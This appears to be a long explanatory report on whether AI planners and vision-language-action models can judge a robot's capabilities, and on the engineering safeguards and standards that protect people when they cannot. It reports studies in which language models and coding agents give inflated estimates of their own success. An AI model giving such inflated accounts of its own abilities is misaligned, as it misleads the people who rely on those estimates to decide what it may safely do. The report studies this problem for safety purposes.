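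A language model's stated confidence that a robot can do a task may have little to do with the robot. Language models learned to talk about confidence from text in which people discuss how hard things are and how sure they feel, and picking up a glass is easy in nearly all of it. Suppose a robot with worn clamp pads has lifted 12 of its last 20 glasses, a success rate of 60 percent. Asked how likely the robot is to lift the next one, the model might answer 95 percent because that is about right for a person. The 20 attempts can't affect the answer unless somebody puts them in the prompt or trains the model on them. Ahn and colleagues noted in 2022 that language models had not observed the outcomes of their own responses.

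The humanoid study offers some evidence that general models have trouble connecting a robot's internal readings to its body. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the robot's joint angles and a scene with two bodies, and asked which body matched the angles. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

| The other body in the scene | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Network trained on this robot |
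|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 43% | 63% | 99.7% |
| An identical robot | 62% | 59% | 99.5% |

The first row is odd because a robot looks very different from a person, so the way the researchers asked the question may explain some of the errors. Recognizing a body also differs from predicting what it can do. Still, a model that can't match joint angles to a picture would have difficulty using those angles to detect a stuck arm.

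A model's stated estimates of its own abilities may still be informative. Reinforcement learning exposes a model to the results of its own actions, and recent software agents forecast their own working times fairly well on average, giving different figures for themselves than for people. An engineer can also put the robot's record in the prompt. The record then supplies most of the information, since working out a success rate such as 12 in 20 takes only division, but the model may be able to extend it sensibly to a taller glass or a wet one. Only a test against the robot's results can show how far to trust such an estimate.

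### New bodies, worn parts and unlisted tasks

The four approaches fail under different conditions:

| | New body | Gradual wear | Sudden damage | Task nobody listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned body model | Needs new movements or images | Misses a weaker grip if the shape is the same | Can detect a changed shape, then needs new data | Covers reach and collisions |
| Written description | Needs a new file | Goes out of date | Goes out of date | Gives the planner facts to reason from |
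| Learned success estimate | Needs new attempts at each skill | Catches up only if learning continues | Wrong until it has learned from new failures | Gives no estimate |
| Asking the model | Answers at once, without evidence from the body | Unaffected unless the prompt mentions it | Unaffected unless the prompt mentions it | Always gives an answer |

Written descriptions and reachability maps are the easiest to update for a new body. An engineer can swap in a new description in seconds, and a program can recompute a map from the new arm's measurements. SayCan would need new attempts at every skill. Learned body models vary more in how much data they need. Hu and Lipson's group used 10,000 images for a simple arm, while KnowBody needed only one recorded movement because it models a few relations and leaves the rest unknown.

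Wear is harder to deal with because it happens without notice. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) lists worn motors, loose joints, drifting sensors, changed loads and replaced hands as changes that may give the controller no explicit signal. Descriptions drawn from manuals are especially likely to miss such changes. *Embodied RAG++* uses a single card for all units of a product, so a robot with five years of wear gets the same card as a new one.

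A robot's estimate of its success rate can adjust to wear more quickly if it averages over fewer past attempts. Suppose that a robot has lifted 1,900 of 2,000 glasses, and that worn pads then lower its success rate from 95 to 80 percent. If it lifts 80 of the next 100 glasses, its lifetime average is still 94.3 percent (1,980 of 2,100), while its average over the last 100 attempts is 80 percent. A shorter window reacts faster still, but with only 20 attempts, a single failure changes the estimate by five percentage points.

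Learned body models are best suited to sudden damage. According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), these models need many samples but can handle very large changes. Methods that adjust the robot's movements directly often assume that the damaged body still resembles the original.

Collecting those samples is itself risky because the robot has to move while its model is wrong. Bongard's method picks the movement for which the candidate models' predictions differ most, which is also the one the robot can least predict. This is efficient for a small machine alone on a bench, but a robot with heavy steel arms would have to do it well away from people or use only slow, weak movements that provide less information.

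Damage can also spoil what a robot learned earlier. For example, a robot might learn to press a pen lightly at a certain height, then discover that its estimate of the finger length was off by a centimeter. The original observation is still true, but the pen-tip height inferred from it was wrong. Lou and colleagues therefore have KnowBody recalculate what it learned from the original observations and test the results before reusing them.

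For a task nobody listed, such as folding a fitted sheet, a body model can check whether the arms would reach the corners, and a description of the robot can supply the width of the grippers, but neither gives a probability of success. The language model will give one, but the other methods provide no estimate to compare it with, so an overestimate is hard to catch before the robot tries the task.

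None of the four approaches produces H automatically. A written description probably comes closest, because it can include facts that bear on harm even when nobody foresaw the task. If the two-armed robot's file includes the fact that its clamps have no heat sensors, a planner could infer that the robot shouldn't hand anyone a pan from the stove until something else has measured the pan's temperature.

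## Can a machine's account of its own capabilities be checked?

If a planner estimates that the two-armed robot has a 95 percent chance of lifting a glass, somebody can have the robot try a hundred times and count the successes. The count could be evidence for three different claims. The weakest is that the planner's estimates match past results. A stronger claim is that they predict new cases, such as wet glasses, an unfamiliar kitchen or a replacement clamp. The claim that matters most to bystanders is that they give a reliable upper limit on the rate of rare harm, for example that the robot drops a glass on somebody's foot less than once in a thousand lifts. A hundred lifts are enough to test the first claim but far too few to test the third.

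### Right on average

Estimates can be well calibrated and still be useless for choosing between attempts. Researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*, how well the estimates separate attempts that succeed from those that fail.

Suppose the robot's worn clamp pads can hold dry glasses but not wet ones, and 60 of the hundred glasses are dry. Planner A assigns every glass a 60 percent chance of being held. Planner B assigns the dry glasses a 95 percent chance and the wet ones 90 percent.

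| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for 60 dry glasses (all lifted) | 60% | 95% |
| Estimate for 40 wet glasses (all dropped) | 60% | 90% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.39 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.33 |

*Expected calibration error* is the gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each group of attempts with similar estimates, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. For planner B, it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.39. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5. The *Brier score* is the average of (c − y)², where c is the estimate and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and the score depends on both calibration and discrimination.

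Planner A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives wet and dry glasses the same figure, so changing that figure would not help distinguish them. Planner B would have the robot drop 40 glasses, but an engineer could easily fix it by replacing 95 with 100 and 90 with 0.

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods of predicting whether a robot's attempt at a simulated task would succeed. One method, close to planner A, always gave the average success rate from earlier attempts. It had the lowest calibration error of the four, at 0.017, and an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The paper's own method had a calibration error of 0.062 and an AUROC of 0.876. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the constant predictor as better calibrated than the paper's method.

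### What coding agents expect of themselves

The most direct tests of whether language models can forecast their own success come from programming, where software can check the result.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python problems. They asked each model to estimate, without solving the problem, the percentage chance that it would get it right in a single attempt. They warned the model that it might have to solve the problem later and that failing then would be a very serious mistake. The model attempted the problem in a separate session. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling the problems they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the GPT and Llama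 families did not show this trend.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a wrong one. The models could decline any contract. The researchers chose problems so that a model would fail half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. After a few contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of those offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made roughly nothing. Both models' decisions were close to rational given their own estimates of their chances of success, so the poor results came mainly from estimates that were too high.

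The researchers also had ten models work on longer software repairs and give a new estimate after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as the work progressed, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that reasoned at length before acting gave no better estimates than models that did not.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder code repairs, which changed about four files on average. One agent wrote each repair. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after inspecting the finished repair. The second agent could read files but not run the code. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

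| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the finished repair did not clearly improve the models' estimates of whether it would work. The AUROC for estimates made afterwards was 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude, none clearly better than chance. Estimates made beforehand scored slightly higher for all three models, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be luck. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking repair raises the model's confidence. In one of their examples, the agent estimated a 45 percent chance of success beforehand because an exact setting was hard to know without outside documentation. The repair looked tidy but failed, and the agent's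 estimate after reading it was 82 percent.

Claude's growing doubt during a task did not predict failure either. When the researchers asked it partway through to estimate its chance of success, its average estimate fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way in to 17 percent at three quarters, but the drop was slightly larger on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed.

Looking for bugs lowered the estimates. The reduction seemed larger on failures for Claude and Gemini, but was about the same on successes and failures for GPT. A simple statistical correction calibrated GPT's original estimates far better, with an error of 0.01 compared with 0.30 after looking for bugs. But the correction doesn't change the order of the estimates, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. With this correction, GPT is much like planner A, in that its estimates are right on average but give little indication of which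 repair will fail.

### From repairs to robots

These results are weak evidence of how large the errors would be in a robot. Kaddour and colleagues chose hard repairs, and a model that estimates a 77 percent chance of success on nearly every task looks very overconfident when it succeeds 22 percent of the time. The same model would look underconfident if it controlled a robot that succeeded 95 percent of the time. Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, and recent agents forecast their own working times fairly well on average.

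The difficulty of telling good attempts from bad ones is more likely to carry over to robots. A coding agent can read nearly everything that determines whether its repair will work, because the program is text, but a robot's planner usually can't observe the state of the clamp pads or the slack in a joint. The records the planner learned from also mostly describe people picking up glasses. Neither study tested this, so the claim rests only on what the planner can observe.

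The contract experiment gives more reason for hope. Some models made much better decisions once the prompt included their own failures, and a robot can log its failures too. However, the models lost only an imaginary dollar for each wrong program, while a robot would have to drop real glasses to build up the same kind of record.

### Confidence inside the motor commands

A VLA produces movements instead of text, so one can't just ask it for a percentage. Some VLAs assign probabilities to their movements, though. OpenVLA, for example, describes each movement with seven numbers and picks each number from a list of options, each with its own probability. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) averaged the probabilities of the chosen options and tested whether the average predicted success, using four VLAs and sets of 500 simulated trials.

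In several settings the averages were reasonably well calibrated, even though nobody had trained the models to predict success. For OpenVLA, calibration improved sharply until about the middle of the task, then leveled off or got worse. The late decline occurs because the probabilities measure the model's confidence in its next movement, which may be high even after a failure such as knocking over a wine bottle. Zollo and Zemel suggest letting a robot gather more information while it is still clear of a fragile object, and checking its confidence before contact.

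Zollo and Zemel also found that averaging OpenVLA's confidence over 20 paraphrases of the instruction cut its calibration error by up to about 40 percent. All of these results came from simulation, with models fine-tuned for the tasks being tested. They estimate that a comparable study on physical robots would take thousands of runs, and they leave other robot bodies to future work.

On longer tasks, OpenVLA's confidence did not help identify failures. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.45 on 100 test set-ups, no better than guessing. Godwin then trained the model on pairs of successful and failed attempts to make it more confident in the successful ones. This raised the AUROC to 0.73, but average task success fell from 58 to 55 percent. The drop may be due to chance, but the training did change the controller, and a check that changes the controller can also change the limits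 it is meant to describe.

A small separate program that read OpenVLA's internal state without changing its movements reached 0.64. Godwin's data are not enough to establish that the retrained model was really better than the separate program. For a robot near people, the separate program looks like the more sensible starting point.

*VLAConf* also leaves the controller alone. It measures how closely the VLA's internal state resembles its state during successful demonstrations at the same stage of the task, and converts the result into a probability using a set of attempts with known outcomes. Huang and colleagues tried it as a trigger for calling in an expert controller. Without help, the simulated robot succeeded in 88.7 percent of attempts. Calling the expert in the riskiest 10 percent raised this to 94.7, whereas calling it in a random 9 percent gave 89.7. (They picked out the riskiest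 attempts after seeing each one in full, which a working robot couldn't do.)

The method still worked in scenes with changed lighting, layouts and camera positions, but Huang and colleagues first refitted the probabilities on labeled attempts from each new set of scenes. The results are therefore good evidence that engineers can adapt the method to new conditions, but much weaker evidence that it would work in a new kitchen before anyone has labeled attempts there.

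All of these scores predict success or failure, not harm, and averaging them over a whole attempt can hide a dangerous moment. Suppose an attempt has 200 movements, and the model's uncertainty is 5 percent on 199 of them and 90 percent on the other. The average is 5.4 percent, lower than for an uneventful attempt at a steady 6 percent. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead averages uncertainty over a short sliding window, uses the highest of those averages, and reports better predictions of failure. With a window of five movements, the example attempt would score 22 percent.

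### Testing from the outside

An inspector who cannot access a robot's internal state, or does not want to rely on it, can instead give the robot tasks and build a model of its capabilities from what happens. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (2023) introduces one such method, called QACE. The resulting model describes each capability in terms a user can understand, with the conditions it requires and the probability of each outcome. One of the paper's examples is the conditions under which a self-driving car can back out of a garage.

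For the glass-lifting robot, such a model might contain an entry like this:

- *Lift a glass.* Requires one free clamp. If the glass is dry: lifted 97 percent of the time, dropped 3 percent. If it is wet: lifted 10 percent, dropped 90 percent.

A planner could use this entry directly, but the entry is correct only if the inspector recorded whether the glass was wet. Otherwise, the trials would produce a single success rate that is wrong whether the glass is wet or dry. The robot must also stay the same between trials, and somebody must be able to recreate the starting situation each time. QACE can run its trials in a simulator when real ones would be dangerous, but the results then depend on the simulator's accuracy.

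*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind turned a video generator, Veo 2, into a simulator for testing robots. The team fine-tuned Veo 2 on recordings of robots. Given the current images from a robot's four cameras and its next planned poses, the generator produces the images that should follow. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can then act on those images as if they were real. People watch the resulting video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

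The researchers compared the simulator with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of a vision-language-action model on one type of two-armed robot. The simulator ranked the versions accurately. It also correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would hurt performance more than an unfamiliar background, and that soft toys left nearby would matter least.

The simulator also exposed dangerous behavior without endangering anyone. The researchers used an image editor to add hazards to ordinary scenes. In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot did the same.

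But the simulated success rates were lower than the real ones. This hardly matters when choosing between two versions of a model, though a bound on rare harm requires accurate rates. Episodes lasted only eight seconds, and the generator simulated contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one case, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

A video-based simulator may also share the planner's human-derived priors. Veo learned from a huge collection of general video before it was trained on robots, and most video of hands presumably shows human ones. It might therefore show a steel clamp holding an egg as gently as fingers would. A hot pan and a cold one can look identical on video, so a simulated handover could go smoothly with either. Choromanski and colleagues didn't test whether the simulator shares these priors, and a robot with an unusual body would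 be the obvious one to test it with.

### Counting accidents that haven't happened

Suppose that an inspector runs n trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent confidence bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

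*Butter-Bench* gave each model five tries at each task. Even if all five succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is 45 percent, because a robot that fails 45 percent of the time will still succeed in all five trials about one time in twenty. The table shows how slowly the bound falls with more trials, assuming that a trial takes five minutes and the robot works around the clock.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate not yet ruled out | Time needed |
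|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 25 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 4 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 days |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 104 days |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 percent takes 299 trials if none fail, or 473 if one does. In the physical tests of *VLAConf*, a robot arm succeeded at a task with a cup and a table in 48 of 50 attempts, so its true failure rate could be as high as 12 percent.

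These numbers can be converted into H, the expected harm of an attempt. In the kitchen examples, an action counted as safe if H was at most 1, on a scale where a serious injury scores 100. If an attempt either goes well or causes a serious injury, H is 100 times the probability of injury, so the limit corresponds to a probability of 1 percent. Showing by trial alone that the two-armed robot can safely hand over a pan would therefore take 299 handovers without a burn. These trials could use a dummy hand with a temperature sensor instead of a person. Even so, 1 percent is a generous limit, because a robot that handed over ten pans a day could burn somebody every ten days on average and still meet it.

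The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the robot's later work. Three hundred handovers of cold pans are no evidence about hot ones.

### When the robot should ask

An estimate doesn't have to be accurate to be useful if the robot asks for help at the right times. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, turn this idea into a statistical guarantee with a system called KnowNo. It uses a technique called *conformal prediction*, which needs a set of example situations for which people have marked the correct next step. The procedure has five stages:

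1. In each example, a language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then gives each option a probability.
2. The example's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, ε. With N examples, the system sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This is the cutoff, q.
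4. In a new situation, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose there are 19 examples and ε is 0.1, so the cutoff is the 18th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. Somebody tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. The model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, so the system keeps both and the robot asks which one to use.

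The correct step is guaranteed to be among the options kept at least 1 − ε of the time. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90 percent, chance of being among the lowest 18, and in those cases the correct option passes the cutoff.

This argument does not require the model to be calibrated. A poor model lowers the threshold for keeping options, so the system asks more questions. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and extended the method to plans with several steps by scoring each plan on its worst step. Their system needed 10 to 24 percent less human help than the systems they compared it with.

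The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly and that the controller can carry out the chosen step. It also assumes that new situations come from the same source as the examples, and a new body breaks this assumption even if the kitchen stays the same. Suppose people marked the examples for a robot with legs, and an engineer then installs the system on the small wheeled one. At the top of the step to the laundry room, the model gives 0.93 to carrying the towels down and 0.04 to asking a person to take them. Only carrying them down passes the 0.15 threshold, so the robot drives off the edge without asking. A strong human-derived prior is the worst case for this method because it can leave the robot with a single, wrong option.

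New examples marked for the wheeled robot would help, but perhaps not enough. With 400 examples and an error rate of 10 percent, the cutoff is the 361st-lowest score, which leaves 39 above it. If 39 or fewer of the examples involve a step, the robot could choose wrongly in all of them and the guarantee would still hold, because it limits only how often the robot is wrong on average, regardless of whether the errors involve steps or teaspoons.

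A working robot can violate the assumption even if its body stays the same. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) gives three reasons: each decision affects the next situation, conditions change, and people provide the correct answer only occasionally. Newer variants of the technique can handle changing data, but according to *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023), they guarantee the right error rate only over the long run, not at each moment. For example, a robot could meet a 10% target by making 900 good decisions followed by 100 bad ones.

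Another remedy is to use more varied examples. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) studied a failure alarm for VLAs that uses conformal prediction to set its threshold. They added attempts with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train the alarm and set its threshold. The alarm then separated failures from successes better in new conditions, both in simulation and on a real arm.

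The real-world scores were still modest. With one of the two VLAs on the real arm, the F1 score for detecting failures rose from 0.41 to 0.54 on average across alarm settings, but an alarm that went off on every attempt would have scored 0.73. The added variety covered scenes and wording but not bodies, which would require collecting attempts on each body.

### A short list of permitted jobs

One objection to every check described so far is that nobody can list all of a robot's limits in advance, so nobody can test them all. Choromanski and colleagues write of a "long tail" of commonsense constraints, such as not putting plastic on a stove or leaving broken glass on the floor. *Butter-Bench* reached a similar conclusion about physical constraints after its robot fell down the stairs.

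The usual reply is to list permitted jobs instead of dangers. An engineer might allow the two-armed robot to move closed cardboard boxes of up to 5 kilograms between two sets of shelves, on a level floor, in a room without people. An inspector can test this limited set of boxes and shelves, which would be impossible with an endless list of dangers.

Even ten kinds of box, ten loads and six shelf positions make 600 combinations. If the inspector runs 299 trials on combinations drawn at random and sees no failures, the average failure rate is probably below 1 percent. But suppose one combination always fails, such as the tallest box on the top shelf with its weight to one side. It adds only 0.17 percentage points to the average failure rate, and 299 random trials have a 61 percent chance of missing it. Testing every combination 299 times would take about 20 months.

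For limits that engineers understand, such as weight and reach, testing a few extreme cases can replace testing many ordinary ones. If a robot can hold its heaviest load at its farthest reach without tipping, it can hold a lighter one closer in. This doesn't work for the VLA's errors, which may depend on the color of the box.

The robot also has to detect when a job is no longer on the list. It can weigh a box by lifting it slightly, but it may have no way to sense that somebody has just mopped the floor. People then have to guarantee conditions like a dry floor themselves, which is much more realistic in a warehouse than in a home. The reply therefore works for narrow jobs but not for a robot that is supposed to do whatever its owner asks.

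Changes to the robot require more testing. A software update can alter the robot's limits even if the hardware stays the same, and strictly speaking the count of clean trials then restarts from zero. A manufacturer that updated its model every month would need 25 hours of clean trials each time to restore a 1 percent bound for just one job.

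## What protects people when the model is wrong about its body?

Thorough testing can still miss some of a planner's errors about the robot's body. Telling the planner that the robot has wheels, or training it on written limits, makes such errors rarer but doesn't rule them out. Engineers therefore add safeguards that work regardless of what the planner assumes. Some check a plan against the robot's measurements before the robot moves. Others limit the robot's speed, its force or how close it can get to people. Each catches different mistakes, and nearly all depend on correct measurements of the body.

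### Checks between the plan and the motors

*The Law of Task-Achieving Body Motion* (2026) formalizes the most basic check, which is whether a robot can perform a motion. It can if, at every moment, its joints stay within their limits for position, speed and acceleration, and no part of the robot hits another part. Existing motion-planning software can test this before the robot moves.

Engineers can add checks that compare the robot's limits with the scene, such as a jar's width with the gripper's opening, or a step's height with what the wheels can climb. But the software can't check a step without knowing its height, and the towel robot's laser never detected the drop. Payload is even harder to check, because the robot has to start lifting a box to find out what it weighs.

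Some checks also repair the plan. In *SHRIMP* (2026), if a planned movement would leave the gripper too far from an object, the software substitutes a position from its own tracking of the object. It also inserts retreating movements to keep two arms from colliding.

*Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning* (Tankersley, Amiri Golilarz and Korivand, October 2026) describes a stricter system. The planner, GPT-5 mini, may name the object to pick up, where it should go, a preferred direction of approach and any objects to avoid. A program rejects the answer if it contains coordinates, joint angles, gripper widths or a claim of success.

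Ordinary software then calculates the movement from depth images and the geometry of the arm and gripper. If the planner names a vase to avoid, for example, the software measures the vase, adds a margin for the gripper and treats the enlarged shape as solid. The planner could be wrong about the gripper's width without affecting that margin. When a step fails, the planner receives a description of the failure and can propose another step under the same rules.

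The system completed 37 of 40 tasks with a simulated Franka arm, while a weaker version completed 4. Both versions had the same geometric checks, but the weaker one lacked a small vision-language model that helped identify objects and confirm results, so the comparison measures that model's contribution. Tankersley and colleagues used only tasks that the arm's software supported, and they don't report how many impossible plans the checks stopped. They also ran no payload test and used no physical robot. Their results show that a robot can do useful work under strict checks, but not how much danger the checks prevent.

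People can also infer too much from a passed check. *Agentic Robotics* (2026) points out that a reachability check covers only the target position, so the grasp may still fail. It recommends that software report exactly which condition it tested.

Checks of reach and fit also show little about how a movement will affect other objects. *ForeSay* (Xie, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained model to predict the results of 500 possible movements at each step. The system discarded the 20 percent of usable candidates that scored highest for unwanted contact, then chose the best of the rest. In simulation, it put an object in a basket without disturbing anything else in 84.1 percent of trials, compared with 38.3 percent when a VLM chose the movements directly. A trained predictor can also be wrong about the body, so this safeguard is less independent than physical measurement.

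### Keeping a distance

In many factories, a laser scanner measures the distance between the robot and the nearest person. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells with two zones. The robot slows down steadily as somebody crosses the outer zone and stops if they enter the inner one, whether the model's plan is good or bad.

The inner zone has to be large enough for the robot to stop before the person arrives. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists the distances to add up. With the margins for measurement error folded into C, the minimum separation is

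S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + D_s + C

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot toward each other, T_r is the system's reaction time, and T_s and D_s are the time and distance the robot needs to brake. C also allows for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, assumed a person walking at 1.6 meters per second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 meters per second squared and an allowance of 0.25 meters. With those values, a robot moving at 1 meter per second needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 meters to brake, so

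S = 1.6 × 0.55 + 1 × 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 1.48 meters

The person covers 0.88 meters of that. Slowing the robot to 0.25 meters per second reduces the separation to 0.70 meters.

The calculation uses the robot's braking rate, not the planner's beliefs. If a heavy box halves that rate, the required distance grows to 2.32 meters. If the zone was set for the robot without a load, someone could reach the robot while it was still moving.

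### Limiting the force of contact

When people and robots have to work within reach of each other, engineers can allow contact but limit how much it hurts. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how a force limit becomes a speed limit. The method treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring with stiffness k. Compressing the spring until it pushes back with the maximum allowed force, F_max, takes a certain amount of energy, and the collision must not deliver more. This gives

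v_max = F_max / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h

The effective masses m_r and m_h are how much of the robot's and the person's mass takes part in the collision. As an invented example, suppose F_max is 300 newtons, k is 25,000 newtons per meter, m_r is 10 kilograms, and m_h is 40 kilograms. The robot may then move at up to 0.67 meters per second. If it is carrying the 25-kilogram box, m_r rises to 35 kilograms and the limit falls to 0.44 meters per second.

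Pressure needs its own limit because 100 newtons spread over 20 square centimeters of padding is a push, while the same force from the corner of a steel clamp can break the skin. The type of contact also matters, because a hand trapped between a clamp and a table can't recoil the way an arm can when it is knocked aside.

### What the standards cover

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the tools and the work cell. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition with the 2011 edition, which named four ways for people and robots to work together but gave few details.

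ISO/TS 15066, a separate document, supplied those details in 2016, and Part 2 now includes them. The separation formulas are in a mandatory annex. The force and pressure limits, which cover 29 regions of the body, are in an annex that is formally only informative, but the main text refers to them and requires installers to measure contact forces and pressures. ISO (2025) still describes ISO/TS 15066 as a complement to the new Part 2. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, Part 1 now specifies a test of the maximum force for one class of robot.

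Another new requirement protects safety settings against unauthorized changes. Hartmann and colleagues discuss it as a cybersecurity measure, but it is also useful for a robot with an AI planner, because the planner should not be able to raise the robot's speed limit.

This standard would not cover either of the kitchen robots at home. ISO (2025) excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public from Part 1, and Part 2 has the same exclusions. Even in a factory, Part 2 does not cover the hazards that arise when a mobile platform carries an arm around the building. ISO 13482 covers mobile robots outside industry.

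### When stopping means falling

Cutting the power makes most industrial machines safe, but a humanoid that loses power mid-step falls over, possibly onto somebody. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

Researchers at Siemens put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a partly enclosed cell of 3 by 1.5 meters, where it carried a one-inch cube between two stations. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it, guarded the open side. In a Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines, two monitored switches cut the power, and about 1.5 dangerous failures are expected per billion hours. In the humanoid's cell, a wireless message and the robot's own balancing software replace those switches, and nobody has established a failure rate for them.

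The G1 also stops slowly. Ding and colleagues give a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it the robot's own stopping time. A person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers 1.76 meters in that time, which is more than the width of the cell. The robot may also be walking toward the curtain. If it is on one foot when the signal arrives, it has to finish the step before it can stop, and stopping too abruptly could make it fall.

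The researchers cut the robot's communication link 12 times, and each time the robot came to a stable stand within 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but 12 successes are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Standards for balancing robots are at an early stage. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, reports that most existing robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable without active control. BSI, the British standards body, says that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots and that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around. ISO is developing a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, but it covers only industrial sites that exclude or restrict the public, and it was still a committee draft in mid-2026. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for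 humanoid robotics are being built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication before mid-2028 looks unlikely.

China is considering a broader set of standards. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to write at least 100 by 2028. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that on December 2 the industry ministry announced a consultation on mandatory national standards for humanoids, including standards for mechanical and electrical safety. The consultation is about whether to start writing these standards, so they don't yet protect anyone.

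### Changing a command as little as possible

A *safety filter* works between a VLA and the motors, and changes a command only if it would be unsafe. Engineers first choose a function h of the robot's state x that is zero or positive whenever the robot is safe. It might be the distance from the gripper to a person's hand, minus a margin of 10 centimeters. All the states with h ≥ 0 form the *safe set*. The filter accepts a command a only if

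ḣ(x, a) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

where ḣ is how fast h would change under that command, and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The robot may approach the edge of the safe set quickly from far away, but has to slow down as it gets closer. If the command fails this test, the filter replaces it with the nearest one that passes:

minimize |ã − a|² over all commands ã that satisfy the inequality

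Suppose α(h) is 2h and the gripper is 30 centimeters from the hand. Then h is 0.2 meters, and the gripper may approach at up to 0.4 meters per second. The filter would leave a command of 0.3 meters per second unchanged and reduce a command of 0.6 to 0.4.

The guarantee holds only for the body in the filter's model. If the gripper is holding a 30-centimeter ladle that the model leaves out, the filter still allows a speed of 0.4 meters per second when the ladle is already touching the person's hand.

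*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) measured a similar effect on a simulated arm reaching past a fragile object. When the filter guarded only the gripper, the robot disturbed the object in 31.3 percent of attempts. Guarding the wrist and forearm as well reduced this to 25.2 percent. The elbow and upper arm were still unguarded, and errors in locating the object probably explain many of the remaining disturbances.

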